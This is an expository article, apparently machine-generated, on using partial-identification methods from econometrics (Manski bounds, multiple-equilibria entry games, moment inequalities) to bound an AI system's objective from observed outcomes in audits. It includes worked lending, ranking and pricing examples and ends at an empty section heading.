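# Bounding an AI system's objective from observed outcomes: partial identification in audits, regulation and liability

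## Why outcomes narrow down an AI system's objective without revealing it

Partial identification is a branch of econometrics. When data and assumptions cannot determine an unknown quantity exactly but can rule out some of its possible values, its methods compute the values that remain. Economists developed these methods mostly to study firms, workers and patients, but the same reasoning applies to AI systems. Regulators, courts and outside researchers can often see what a pricing algorithm charged or what a feed displayed, and what people did next, without seeing the code, the model's weights or the company's internal documents. An audit that relies only on observed actions and results is an outcome-only audit.

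Such an auditor usually wants to know the system's objective, which is the quantity that an analyst models its choices as maximising. Economists call this quantity a payoff or a utility, and machine-learning researchers call it a reward function. An analyst can use the word "objective" without assuming that the system wants anything or that its code contains a formula for the objective.

To infer an objective from outcomes, an auditor first needs a behavioural assumption about how the system's objective relates to its actions. The simplest is that the system always takes the best action available. Each observed choice then rules out every objective under which another available action would have scored higher. Computer scientists call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised all the reward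 functions that make a given policy (a rule for choosing actions) optimal, and treated the size of that set as the main difficulty. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity remains for several common kinds of data, and found that several reward functions often fit equally well even with infinite data.

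### The same behaviour from different objectives

Much of the difficulty in identifying an AI system's objective arises because other people and systems adapt to its behavior. Pricing software responds to rivals that are also responding to its prices, and a feed ranks posts from creators who have already learned what it promotes. Once everyone has adjusted, the auditor sees only how the system acts in that settled pattern, not how it would act in a different one.

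*On Feasible Rewards in Multi-Agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Freihaut and Ramponi, 2024) uses the stag hunt to show how little one settled pattern of behavior can establish about payoffs. In this standard game, two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. The usual version has two Nash equilibria, combinations of choices from which neither hunter gains by switching alone: both hunt stag, or both hunt hare. If an observer sees the hunters settle on stag, the observer can infer only that each does at least as well with stag as with hare when the other hunts stag, which gives one inequality per hunter. The observation doesn't constrain either hunter's payoffs when the other hunts hare, because neither ever did.

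Very different payoffs satisfy those two inequalities. In one of Freihaut and Ramponi's examples, each hunter gets 2 if both hunt stag, 0 if they choose differently and −1 if both hunt hare, so stag is the better choice whatever the other does. In another, each still gets 2 if both hunt stag, but a hunter who switches to hare alone also gets 2, the one left hunting stag gets −1, and each gets −10 if both hunt hare. If hunter 2 switched to hare, hunter 1 would follow in the usual game but stay with stag in either of these examples. An auditor who had watched a thousand joint stag hunts could not tell which response to expect.

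Different objectives can also produce the same behaviour when that behaviour depends only on average rewards. Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026), in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*, study a follower that responds, somewhat noisily, to a leader's fixed mix of actions. In their model the follower's behaviour depends only on the average reward of each of its own actions over that mix. If the leader is a rival that prices high half the time and low half the time, an action averages 0.5 whether it earns 1 against high prices and 0 against low ones, the reverse, or 0.5 against both. All three possibilities produce the same behaviour until the rival changes its mix. Bergerault and colleagues proved that in some games no method based on observing a single fixed pair of strategies can guarantee, with probability above one half, that a leader relying on the learned reward comes within a certain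 fixed distance of its best result, however many observations there are. When the leader deliberately varies its own strategy, the shortfall shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of interactions. An outside auditor seldom controls a rival's strategy, though a new entrant or a change in the rules may supply some of the same variation.

How a system weighs the results of others is a further source of ambiguity. Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, model an agent's objective as its own reward plus a weight, positive or negative, times the average reward of the others in its group. A weight of zero makes the agent selfish, and a weight of −1 makes it value harm to others as much as its own gain. Even an observer who knows the weight cannot determine the agent's own reward from its conduct in one group. Observing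 the agent in several groups reduces the ambiguity, since a candidate objective may explain its conduct in one group and fail in another. Under conditions on how much the groups differ, two groups per agent are enough to recover the rewards up to a constant. The result assumes that agents know each other's rewards and care about all partners equally, which is less plausible for competing algorithms than for people who have long worked together.

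Language models raise the same difficulty even when there is no rival. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) points out that two reward functions may lead to identical outputs during training but very different behaviour once the inputs change. The paper proposes that safety audits compute the set of reward functions consistent with a model's behaviour instead of a single estimate, and presents this as an open research problem.

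### Identification and sampling error

Two separate problems can keep an auditor from the right answer. The first is sampling error, which arises because the auditor has seen only some of the system's decisions, and another batch would have given slightly different averages. This error shrinks as the batch grows. The second is an identification problem, which remains even if the auditor knows the distribution of the data exactly. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, traces the formal distinction to the economist Tjalling Koopmans, who in 1949 proposed assuming complete knowledge of that distribution to ask what would still be unknown.

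Computer scientists can reproduce this situation in a simulation, where they know everything. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) computed the optimal policy for a reward they had chosen, then tried to reconstruct the reward from the exact policy and the exact rules of the environment. The reconstructed reward was wrong, even though it led to nearly the same policy. Frauen and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which the only evidence on whether a design change helped users comes from an automated judge that favours long answers. Collecting more verdicts makes the estimate more precise but does not remove the bias.

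A quantity is point identified if unlimited data and the assumptions leave exactly one possible value for it, and partially identified if they rule out some values but leave more than one. The identified set contains all the values consistent with the assumptions and the distribution of the data. If the set is an interval, its ends are sharp bounds, which nobody can narrow without different data or stronger assumptions. Looser bounds that still contain the truth describe an outer set. Outer sets make less use of the evidence, but Molinari (2020), in *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification*, notes that they are often much easier to compute and are sometimes enough to answer the question, such as whether a policy's effect is at least zero.

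### A lender that approves 70% of applicants

The simplest identified set comes from missing data. The economist Charles Manski derived it in 1989 for a survey of homeless people, some of whom the interviewers could not find again six months later. A lending system has the same problem and is a closer example to AI audits.

Suppose the system approves 70% of applicants, and 10% of those approved default. An auditor wants to know how many would default if the lender approved everyone, perhaps to judge whether its refusals are excessive. The overall rate is a weighted average:

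overall default rate = 0.70 × 0.10 + 0.30 × q

q is the default rate that the refused applicants would have had. There are no data on q, because people who get no loan cannot default on it, but q is a proportion and so must lie between 0 and 1. Setting q to 0 gives a rate of 7%, and setting it to 1 gives 37%. These are Manski's worst-case bounds, so called because they assume nothing about the missing cases. They are also sharp, meaning that every rate from 7% to 37% corresponds to some possible q.

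The interval is 30 percentage points wide, which is the share of applicants the lender refused. The default rate among the approved has a standard error of about 1.1 percentage points with 1,000 applications and about 0.04 with a million. More applications of the same kind therefore make the estimates of the interval's ends more precise but don't narrow the interval. If the lender instead approved a random sample of the people it now refuses, the auditor could estimate q directly.

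Sharpness can be lost unnoticed, even in a problem this small. In an example from Molinari, two thirds of the outcomes are observed, spread evenly between 0 and 3. Worst-case bounds on the share of outcomes below each threshold are sharp for any one threshold. Together they form a band that is only an outer set, because some distributions whose curves stay inside it are impossible. One such curve puts only one ninth of the population between 1 and 2, although the observed cases alone put two ninths there.

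### Narrower bounds and weaker credibility

A 30-point interval may be too wide to act on. Assumptions can narrow it, and the lender's case shows how much each one helps.

| Assumption about the refused applicants | Default rate if everyone were approved |
|---|---|
| None | 7% to 37% |
| They would default at least as often as those approved | 10% to 37% |
| They would default at least as often, and at most three times as often | 10% to 16% |
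| They would default exactly as often | 10% |

The "at least as often" in the second row seems safe if the lender has any skill, although a lender that discriminates might be refusing good risks. The factor of three in the next row would need evidence, perhaps from another lender with laxer rules. Few would defend the last assumption, which gives a single number by supposing that the lender refuses people for reasons unrelated to whether they would repay. Statisticians call such data missing at random, and Manski complains that researchers routinely make this assumption because it gives a single answer.

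Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility: the more an analyst assumes, the less reason others have to believe the conclusion. The law provides no way to measure credibility. In practice, an analyst following it starts from the data with as few assumptions as possible, then adds them one at a time and reports the range each time. Ho and Rosen (2015), in *Partial Identification in Applied Research*, found economists doing much the same in studies of wages, auctions and market entry, varying the assumptions to see how much the estimated set changed.

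Assumptions can also link separate pieces of evidence. Manski imagines three clinicians whose records, taken separately, put patients' probability of survival between 0.4 and 0.7, between 0.2 and 0.6, and between 0.5 and 1. If the three groups of patients have the same true survival probability, it must lie in all three intervals, and therefore between 0.5 and 0.6. The first clinician's interval is the narrowest but doesn't tighten this range, which depends on where the intervals overlap.

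Manski argues that a wide range is worth reporting because it is a finding about the evidence, and that a precise number is no better if it rests on an assumption nobody believes. The statistician William Cochran, who helped propose a worst-case treatment of survey non-response in 1954, later judged the resulting figures too large to be useful. Work on inverse reinforcement learning has also often preferred a single answer to a range. Ng and Russell proposed heuristics for choosing one reward from a large set of candidates, favouring the reward that most sharply separates the observed policy from its alternatives. This is sensible for an engineer who wants a machine to copy a skilled driver, since any reward that reproduces the driving will do. But an auditor who has to state what a company's system optimises would be choosing poorly, because the heuristics provide no evidence about that.

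An auditor can also assign probabilities to the possible objectives, which says more than listing them all but doesn't require choosing one. In *The Alignment Auditor*, Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to produce less toxic text, using a toxicity classifier as the known reward. They then tried to recover that reward from pairs of completions, one from the trained model and one from the original. Their method produces a probability distribution over reward weights and updates it with each round of data. When they retrained the original model on the average recovered reward, toxicity fell about as much as it did under the true one, which is an encouraging result on an actual AI system. But the method needs a starting distribution, in this case a bell curve centred on zero for every weight, and when the data cannot distinguish two rewards, their relative odds come from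 that starting distribution. A bound would include both rewards without ranking them. The experiment also used the model as it was before the training under audit, which an outsider rarely has.

### A ranking platform with one unknown weight

A small example brings these ideas back to objectives. A platform ranks items by a score made of two parts, engagement and user benefit, each on a scale from 0 to 1:

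score = w × engagement + (1 − w) × user benefit

The auditor does not know the weight w, which lies between 0 and 1. The auditor has measurements of each item's engagement and benefit, and observes two choices.

| Item shown (engagement, benefit) | Item passed over (engagement, benefit) | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| A (0.8, 0.3) | B (0.5, 0.7) | w ≥ 0.571 |
| C (0.4, 0.9) | D (0.6, 0.2) | w ≤ 0.778 |

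If the platform always shows the item with the higher score, then A's score is at least B's:

0.8w + 0.3(1 − w) ≥ 0.5w + 0.7(1 − w)

Collecting terms gives 0.3w ≥ 0.4(1 − w), so w is at least 4/7, or 0.571. A leads by 0.3 on engagement but trails by 0.4 on benefit, and only a platform that puts enough weight on engagement would choose it. With C and D, the platform gave up 0.2 of engagement to gain 0.7 of benefit, which means 0.7(1 − w) ≥ 0.2w, and w is at most 7/9, or 0.778. Both limits must hold, as with the three clinicians, so the identified set for w runs from 0.571 to 0.778.

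The auditor has therefore learned that engagement weighs more than half in this platform's ranking and that benefit has some weight, but cannot tell whether w is 0.6 or 0.75. Seeing A beat B another million times would not narrow the range, so the auditor needs a pair with a different trade-off between engagement and benefit. If one item leads by 0.2 on engagement and trails by 0.4 on benefit, the platform is indifferent at w = 0.667, so whichever item it shows rules out roughly half of the remaining interval. A pair in which one item is better on both counts is useless, because the platform would choose that item at any w between 0 and 1.

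All this assumes that the platform's choices are exactly optimal. If they may fall short of the best by some margin, both limits loosen. The assumed form of the score matters even more. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) contains a proof that for any policy, in any environment of the standard type, some reward function makes that policy optimal. An auditor who allows every conceivable objective will therefore never rule out enough to learn anything. The two observed choices are informative because the auditor restricts the score to two measured ingredients and one weight. A company could reasonably dispute that restriction, perhaps because the platform also rewards novelty or measures benefit differently from the auditor.

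Real ranking formulas are similar but have more terms. The code that Twitter, now X, published in 2023 weighted predictions of how a user would react to a post, with a high weight on predicted negative feedback, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* Platforms adjust such weights frequently, according to the same analysis, and Twitter had already updated its file once since the release. In January 2026, X published the code of a new ranking system, and its owner, Elon Musk, promised new releases every four weeks, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported. If the platform chose A over B in March and C over D in May, but changed w in between, the two limits apply to different values of w, and the auditor cannot validly combine them.

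### Why the objective needs a normalisation

The example avoided a problem by making its two weights add up to one. If engagement instead has a weight a and benefit has a separate weight b, the two choices imply 0.3a ≥ 0.4b and 0.7b ≥ 0.2a. Any pair of weights that satisfies these inequalities still satisfies them after both weights are doubled, because doubling every score leaves the order of the items unchanged. Setting both weights to zero also satisfies them. Every item then scores zero, so any choice the platform made was optimal.

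If an auditor allows for the zero objective, under which all outcomes are equally good, no set of observations can exclude it. A system with this objective may behave in any way, including exactly as a system with a real objective would. Amin and Singh (2016) add, in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that a method guaranteed to detect the zero objective would have to make mistakes elsewhere. If it labelled that behaviour "no objective", it would mislabel the system with a real one.

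A normalisation deals with the scaling problem by fixing the objective's scale in advance. Requiring non-negative weights that sum to one keeps one objective from each family that differs only in scale, and it excludes the all-zero objective. *Inverse Optimization* (2021), a survey of methods for recovering objectives from decisions, describes such constraints as an easy remedy. It also describes an ambiguity that remains after the scale is fixed, when a system acts over many steps. A bonus of 5 whenever the system enters some state and a penalty of 5 whenever it leaves cancel over a round trip (with an adjustment if later rewards count for less). Adding them therefore makes the reward at individual steps look quite different but leaves the best course of action the same.

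The auditor can therefore conclude only that if the platform trades engagement against benefit at all, engagement gets more than half the weight. This conclusion also depends on the units. If the auditor had used a scale that halves every benefit figure, the same two choices would put w between 0.4 and 0.636, and "more than half" would no longer follow. The platform's behaviour would be the same, as would the amount of actual benefit it would give up for one more unit of engagement. Before a regulator attaches any consequence to the one-half threshold, someone has to justify treating one unit of engagement as equal to one unit of benefit.

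## How several possible equilibria turn a model's predictions into bounds

The ranking platform chose on its own, so almost every value of its weight w implied exactly one choice between two items. Systems that respond to one another are harder to predict because the best action for each depends on what the others do, and several outcomes may be possible even if every system acts as well as it can. In the usual stag hunt, the payoffs do not determine which of the two Nash equilibria the hunters reach. Something else decides, such as habit, past play or who moves first. Economists call this equilibrium selection, and an outside auditor seldom observes it.

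*Incomplete Simultaneous Discrete Response Model with Multiple Equilibria* (Tamer, 2003) treats a model with several possible equilibria as incomplete, because under some conditions it predicts a set of possible outcomes but not which of them will occur. Such a model still limits how often each outcome can occur, and an auditor can work back from those limits to the objectives. An incoherent model, by contrast, predicts no outcome at all under some conditions. Suppose one seller wants to be in a market only if its rival is not, and the rival wants to be there only if the first seller is. Whatever the two do, one of them gains by switching, so there is no equilibrium unless they randomise.

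### Two agents deciding whether to enter a market

Suppose two firms use automated agents to decide whether to sell in each of many local markets. Agent j earns e_j if it enters alone, e_j - d_j if both agents enter, and nothing if it stays out. The gains e_1 and e_2 vary across markets and are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, which also fixes the units. The losses d_1 and d_2 are the same in every market and also lie between 0 and 1. Both agents know both gains. The auditor sees only which agents entered each market and wants to learn d_1 and d_2, the part of each agent's objective that measures its loss from competition.

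Entering an empty market always pays, so at least one agent enters. The rest of the outcome depends on whether each agent's gain from entering exceeds its loss from competition.

| Gains in the market | Equilibrium | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| e_1 above d_1, e_2 above d_2 | Both enter | (1 − d_1)(1 − d_2) |
| e_1 above d_1, e_2 below d_2 | Only agent 1 enters | (1 − d_1)d_2 |
| e_1 below d_1, e_2 above d_2 | Only agent 2 enters | d_1(1 − d_2) |
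| e_1 below d_1, e_2 below d_2 | Only agent 1 enters, or only agent 2 enters | d_1d_2 |

In the last row, each agent would profit from entering alone but not alongside the other. If agent 1 enters, agent 2 does best to stay out, and vice versa. The model is incomplete because it does not predict which agent will enter.

Joint entry appears in only one row, so its probability is exact:

P(both) = (1 − d_1)(1 − d_2)

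The probability that only agent 1 enters depends on the unknown selection rule. If agent 1 never enters in the last row, the probability is (1 − d_1)d_2. If it always does, the probability is (1 − d_1)d_2 + d_1d_2, which equals d_2. The same reasoning applies to agent 2:

(1 − d_1)d_2 ≤ P(only 1) ≤ d_2

d_1(1 − d_2) ≤ P(only 2) ≤ d_1

*Market structure and multiple equilibria in airline markets* (Ciliberto and Tamer, 2009) extended this argument to games with many firms. The bounds come from an unknown proportion, as they did with the lender's refused applicants. Here, the proportion is how often agent 1 enters when either agent could.

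Suppose that both agents entered in 25% of markets, only agent 1 in 45% and only agent 2 in 30%. The first share requires (1 − d_1)(1 − d_2) = 0.25. The upper bounds require d_2 to be at least 0.45 and d_1 at least 0.30. The lower bounds add no further restriction because the three shares sum to one. The values of (d_1, d_2) that satisfy these conditions form a curve from (0.30, 0.643) to (0.545, 0.45). Every point on the curve reproduces the observed shares exactly, so data from more markets of the same kind cannot rule out any of these points.

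An auditor who reports only the two ranges, 0.30 to 0.545 and 0.45 to 0.643, gives sharp bounds on each loss separately, but the rectangle they form contains many impossible pairs. For instance, if d_1 were 0.30 and d_2 were 0.45, both agents would enter in 38.5% of markets instead of 25%. Kaido, Molinari and Stoye (2019), in *Constraint Qualifications in Partial Identification*, use a similar entry game as an example of an identified set with no area. They note that some well-known estimation results assume a set with an interior, so those results do not apply even to this small game.

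### What a selection rule adds

An auditor who wants a single answer can assume a selection rule. Each point on the curve corresponds to a different one.

| How often agent 1 is the one to enter when either could | d_1 | d_2 |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.300 | 0.643 |
| Half the time | 0.419 | 0.569 |
| 80% of the time | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| Always | 0.545 | 0.450 |

Assuming that each equilibrium occurs half the time gives estimates to three decimal places, but that precision comes wholly from the assumption, since the observed shares are the same in every row. The assumption isn't neutral either. The data don't show which agent loses more from competition, and the answer changes with the assumed split. With an even split, agent 2 loses more, but if the equilibrium in which agent 1 enters occurs more than 80% of the time, agent 1 loses more. A regulator who wanted to know which firm was more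 exposed to its rival would be relying on a guess about how often each equilibrium occurs.

Earlier economists often avoided the problem by predicting a quantity that is the same in every equilibrium. In this game that is the number of entrants, which is two in 25% of markets and one in the rest. If the auditor also assumes that competition hurts both agents equally, they can infer from the number of entrants that it costs each agent 0.5. Ciliberto and Tamer point out that this approach fails when firms differ enough. If one large firm or two small ones could serve a market, the number of entrants also depends on which equilibrium occurs.

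A weaker assumption about selection can still narrow the set. Suppose the firms' listing times suggest that agent 1 usually acts first, and the auditor assumes that agent 1 enters in at least half of the disputed markets. Then d_1 lies between 0.419 and 0.545, and d_2 between 0.45 and 0.569. *An Adversarial Approach to Identification, Computation, and Inference* (Botosaru, Loh and Muris, 2026) develops a method that can impose some such restrictions, provided they are linear in the selection probabilities.

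Different data can help more. Suppose a contract obliges agent 2 to always serve certain markets. In those markets, agent 1 enters whenever e_1 exceeds d_1. If it enters 60% of them, d_1 must be 0.40, and the curve then gives d_2 = 0.583. This assumes that e_1 has the same distribution in these markets as elsewhere. Ciliberto and Tamer, building on Tamer's earlier result, proved a general version. It uses a variable that affects one firm's profit but not its rival's, and that varies so widely that at its extremes the firm is certain to enter or to stay out. Few real variables vary that much, but smaller variation still shrinks the identified set.

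The curve also depends on what the auditor assumes about the gains. Two agents that buy the same demand forecast will tend to find the same markets attractive. In the extreme case where e_1 always equals e_2, both enter only when the common gain exceeds the larger of the two losses. A 25% share of joint entry then implies that the larger loss is 0.75, which is above both earlier ranges. So even if the auditor leaves the selection rule open, the bounds can still be wrong if the auditor makes a wrong assumption about how the gains vary.

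### Competition between airlines

Ciliberto and Tamer applied their method to airlines in the United States, so the results concern firms run by people. Their data cover 2,742 markets in the second quarter of 2001, where a market is a trip between two airports. The six players are American, Delta, United, Southwest, a group of medium-sized airlines and a group of small low-cost carriers. Each player either serves a market or does not, so a market has 64 possible outcomes.

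In the model, an airline's profit depends on market features such as population and distance, its own costs and presence at the two airports, which competitors serve the route, and unobserved factors. For each candidate set of parameter values, Ciliberto and Tamer simulated the unobserved factors many times and found the equilibria for each draw. The lower bound on an outcome's probability was the share of draws in which it was the only equilibrium, and the upper bound was the share in which it was an equilibrium, whether or not there were others. They then looked for parameter values whose bounds contained the outcome frequencies in the data, allowing for sampling error.

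When the effect on competitors could differ by airline, 95% of markets had multiple equilibria that differed in which airlines served them, and 52% had equilibria that differed in the number of airlines. The following intervals are 95% confidence regions for how much each airline's presence reduces the others' profits. The scale is arbitrary, so only comparisons between the figures are meaningful.

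| Airline present | Effect on competitors' profits |
|---|---|
| American | −10.9 to −8.8 |
| Delta | −10.0 to −8.6 |
| United | −10.1 to −4.9 |
| Southwest | −12.9 to −11.0 |
| Small low-cost carriers | −19.6 to −14.6 |

All the intervals exclude zero, so the conclusion that each airline's presence deters others does not depend on a selection rule. Small low-cost carriers appear to have the strongest effect, but this ranking is less certain. When Ciliberto and Tamer removed airport presence from the model, because airlines may choose their networks and routes together, the interval for small carriers became −11.5 to −8.9, which is no stronger than American's in the same version.

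Imposing more structure also changed the other estimates. An earlier type of model assumes that every airline has the same effect on its competitors. Under that assumption, the estimated effect of distance on profit was between 4.4 and 7.0. When the effects could differ, it was between 0.1 and 1.0. The intervals do not overlap, so an assumption that simplified the equilibria had distorted an apparently unrelated result.

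Ciliberto and Tamer also simulated the repeal of the Wright Amendment, a 1979 law that restricted flights from Dallas Love airport. In their preferred version, repeal lowered the probability that no airline would serve a route from the airport by 0.62 to 0.65. They worried that these predictions were too large, but Southwest began connecting services to 43 cities beyond the restricted area after a partial repeal in 2006. In most versions of the model, the equilibria included the observed outcome in only about a third of markets. The results also depend on the assumptions that the unseen factors follow particular distributions and that each airline's wider network is fixed.

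### Sharp sets and the cost of computing them

With two agents, bounds on each outcome's probability capture all the information in the data about d_1 and d_2, but with more agents or more actions, these bounds usually give only an outer set because they constrain outcomes one at a time.

An auditor who checks outcomes only one at a time can keep a parameter value that the data rule out. Suppose that, at one parameter value, a model's equilibria are A and B in 30% of markets and C and D in the other 70%. A and B can then each have any probability up to 0.3, and C and D any probability up to 0.7. Observed shares of 25% for every outcome satisfy all four limits. But A and B together make up 50% of the observations, while their combined probability under the model is only 30%.

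Galichon and Henry (2011) proved that checking every group of outcomes in this way is enough. As *Estimating Discrete Games of Complete Information* (Koh, 2026) restates the theorem, some selection rule can reproduce the data if and only if, for every group, the observed share of the group is no larger than the probability that at least one equilibrium belongs to it. The condition is easily shown to be necessary, since no selection rule can pick an outcome from a group that contains none of the equilibria. The harder part of the proof is showing that it is sufficient. The auditor can therefore compute the sharp set without describing a selection rule.

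Beresteanu, Molchanov and Molinari (2011) derived the same set with a different method. They treated the collection of equilibria in a market as a single random object, and asked whether picking one equilibrium from each collection could produce the observed outcomes. According to Molinari, their method also covers players who randomise and several alternatives to Nash equilibrium.

The number of groups grows very quickly. A three-firm entry game has eight outcomes and therefore 256 groups. The inequalities for the empty group and the group of all eight always hold, which leaves 254 to check for each candidate parameter value and combination of observed market characteristics. In *Inference on Causal and Structural Parameters Using Many Moment Inequalities*, Chernozhukov, Chetverikov and Kato (2013) count 128 inequalities in the version of the airline model that Ciliberto and Tamer used.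 Sharp bounds would require about 2^64, or 18 quintillion.

Many of these inequalities are redundant, so researchers have looked for the shortest list that gives the same sharp set. *Information Based Inference in Models with Set-Valued Predictions and Misspecification* (2024) relies on such a result by Luo, Ponomarev and Wang. If the same combinations of outcomes can be equilibria together at every parameter value, the shortest list is also the same at every value, and the paper can use one list throughout.

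Botosaru and colleagues treat the selection rule as an unknown, so they don't have to list groups. For a given parameter value, they search for the version of the model that comes closest to the observed frequencies. When the number of outcomes is finite, this search is a linear program, a standard problem that computers solve efficiently. If the remaining distance is zero, the parameter value stays in the set. When the exact distance is too hard to calculate, the method can still give upper and lower limits on it, and a lower limit above zero excludes the value. In the two-player entry game, the method recovers the known sharp set.

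Koh instead accepts an outer set to make computation faster, requiring only that the probability of each outcome be no greater than the probability that it is an equilibrium. An outcome is an equilibrium if each player's action is a best response to the others' actions. Once the model accounts for conditions that affect all players in a market, the probability that an outcome is an equilibrium is the product of one simple probability per player. Under common assumptions about the unseen factors, standard optimisation methods can handle the resulting limits on payoffs without searching every combination of values.

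In the game with two automated agents, Koh's conditions would be d_1 ≥ 0.30, d_2 ≥ 0.45 and (1 − d_1)(1 − d_2) ≥ 0.25. They give the same range for each loss as the sharp set, but they also allow the corner at (0.30, 0.45) and the area between it and the curve, which the sharp set rules out. An auditor studying one agent at a time would lose no information in this game, but would in some others.

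Koh tested the method on the decisions of Walmart and Kmart to open stores in 2,065 American counties.

| Method | Effect of the rival's presence | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| Three assumed selection rules | −0.12 to −0.11 (standard error 0.05) | Not reported |
| Koh's outer set | −0.95 to 0 | 112 seconds |
| Approximate sharp set | −0.86 to −0.10 | 14,061 seconds |

The last two rows are 99% confidence regions. The three point estimates suggest a small and precisely known effect, but the approximate sharp set allows one more than seven times as large. Selection does not explain all of the difference, because only the set estimates allow for unseen local conditions that affect both chains. The outer set's upper limit of zero was imposed in advance, so that set alone cannot show that the rival's presence hurts. The sharp set excludes zero, but Koh found it by sampling, which may have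 missed values near its edge.

Koh's other application would be very hard to handle with sharp bounds, because it has 27 possible outcomes, which form about 134 million groups. In each of 55,158 urban neighbourhoods, McDonald's, Burger King and Wendy's each have no outlet, one outlet, or two or more. The outer set took 79 minutes to compute on six parallel processes. In every pairing, a rival's outlets reduced a chain's profit, but the intervals overlapped too much to rank the rivals. The model fitted the data only if the chains' unseen profit factors had a correlation of at least 0.96. This is close to the case where the two agents' gains were always equal, so an analyst who had assumed independence would have been badly wrong.

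Koh compares this method with that of Fan and Yang (2025), who designed a different outer set for firms that make many yes-or-no decisions, such as which products to offer. Their bounds rely on whether a choice would be best whatever competitors did, or would never be best. Neither method always gives tighter bounds.

### Agents that are still adapting

All the airline and retail results assume that the players have reached a Nash equilibrium. Ciliberto and Tamer justify this by treating the observed routes as a long-run outcome, and Molinari adds that firms in a settled industry may know their rivals' profits well. Both arguments are weaker for software that its owners retrain every few weeks and that has no access to a rival's forecasts.

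Learning agents may never settle into an equilibrium. Suppose each agent would gain less from entering than it would lose from competition, and each responds to what the other did last week. If both start outside the market, both enter, since each expects to be alone. Both then lose money and leave, and the cycle repeats. An auditor who treated each week as an equilibrium would take the joint entries as evidence that competition costs the agents little. But the cycle would also leave the market empty every second week, which the equilibrium model rules out. In the example, the observed shares include no empty markets, so this cycle cannot be common there. In other data, a large share of outcomes that the model rules out would be a reason to drop the equilibrium assumption.

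Some conclusions hold even without assuming that players are in equilibrium. Aradillas-Lopez and Tamer (2008), whose work Molinari summarises, replaced that assumption with levels of rationality. At level 1, a player chooses only actions that could be best given something the rival might do. At level 2, it also assumes that its rival is rational at level 1. In simple entry games, they found that predictions from level 2 upward resemble those of Nash equilibrium when players may randomise.

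For the two automated agents, level 1 already puts lower limits on d_1 and d_2. An agent whose gain e_j exceeds its loss from competition d_j profits from entering whatever its rival does, so it stays out only if e_j is below d_j. Agent 1 stayed out of 30% of markets, so d_1 must be at least 0.30, and agent 2 stayed out of 45%, so d_2 must be at least 0.45. These are the same limits as before, and they hold even if the agents don't know each other's gains or haven't finished learning.

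The upper limits no longer hold, even at level 2, because they relied on the assumption that both agents profited whenever both entered. If each sometimes enters because it wrongly expects to be alone, the observed shares are compatible with losses from competition as high as 1. Low regret, a weaker assumption than equilibrium, limits the average loss from such mistakes. Without some restriction of that kind, an auditor could defend the lower limit of 0.30 on agent 1's loss from competition, given the assumed spread of gains, but not the upper limit of 0.545.

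## Inequalities from near-optimal choices, and how to estimate the set from data

The limits on the two entry agents' losses relied on an assumed spread of gains. An auditor who can estimate what each action would have earned does not need that assumption and can instead compare each choice with its alternatives, as in the ranking example. Economists call this reasoning revealed preference. *Moment Inequalities and Their Application* (Pakes, Porter and colleagues, 2014) shows how to use it when agents compete and the data contain errors. The paper applies it to banks, but an auditor could use the same steps on a pricing algorithm.

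### Comparing a choice with its alternatives

Suppose a shop's pricing algorithm maximises profit plus an extra value θ for each sale, perhaps because the shop wants market share. The auditor believes each unit costs the shop $7 and has estimated how many units the shop would sell per day at each price.

| Price | Sales | Profit | Objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| $9 | 130 | $260 | 260 + 130θ |
| $10 | 100 | $300 | 300 + 100θ |
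| $11 | 80 | $320 | 320 + 80θ |
| $12 | 65 | $325 | 325 + 65θ |
| $13 | 50 | $300 | 300 + 50θ |

The algorithm charges $10. If that is the best price, 300 + 100θ is at least 320 + 80θ, so θ is at least $1. Likewise, 300 + 100θ is at least 260 + 130θ, so θ is at most $1.33. The lower bound follows because the algorithm gives up $20 of profit for 20 more sales, and the upper bound because it does not give up a further $40 for another 30.

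On a real day the chosen price may turn out badly. Suppose a storm keeps most customers at home, and the shop sells 50 units at $10 when it could have sold 48 at $11. Taken alone, that day would imply that θ is at least $21. Pakes and colleagues therefore assume only that the chosen action had the best expected result, given the information the agent had at the time. If the algorithm's forecasts are right on average, surprises cancel over many days, and the following condition holds at the true θ:

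average of (objective at the chosen price − objective at the alternative) ≥ 0

This is a moment inequality, a condition that some population average is at least (or at most) zero at the true parameter value. When several agents compete, the condition holds for each of them in every Nash equilibrium, so the auditor doesn't need to know which equilibrium they reached.

The auditor needs to know what the alternative would have earned. If rivals set their prices at the same time as the algorithm, their prices would have been the same whatever it did. If rivals would have reacted, the auditor needs a model of their reaction, or at least a lower bound on the alternative's return.

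Instruments provide further inequalities. An instrument here is a variable that the agent could observe when it chose and that is unrelated to anything important missing from the auditor's data. The auditor uses instruments as weights. For instance, giving weekends a weight of one and weekdays a weight of zero produces an inequality for weekends alone. Each set of weights gives a range for θ, and the true value must lie in all of these ranges. The weights cannot be negative, because that would reverse the inequality. They also cannot depend on events after the choice. Giving extra weight to days that turned out stormy, for example, would bring back the surprises that averaging had removed.

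Pakes and colleagues used this approach to estimate the average cost of a cash machine to 291 banks in Massachusetts in 2002. A bank with ten machines must have expected the tenth to earn at least its cost and an eleventh to earn less. The average revenue from each bank's last machine, estimated at $25,283, is therefore an upper limit on the average cost. The average revenue that one more machine would have brought in, estimated at $24,452, is a lower limit.

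About 5.5% of the banks had no machines, so the upper limit did not include them, although their costs may have been unusually high. Correcting for this, assuming that cost differences between banks were symmetric around the average, raised the upper limit to about $26,500. The 95% confidence interval ran from $20,472 to $30,402. A standard model without surprises could not fit the data. At some banks, one more machine would apparently have earned more than the last one did, so no cost could explain why the bank stopped where it did.

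### Information the auditor lacks

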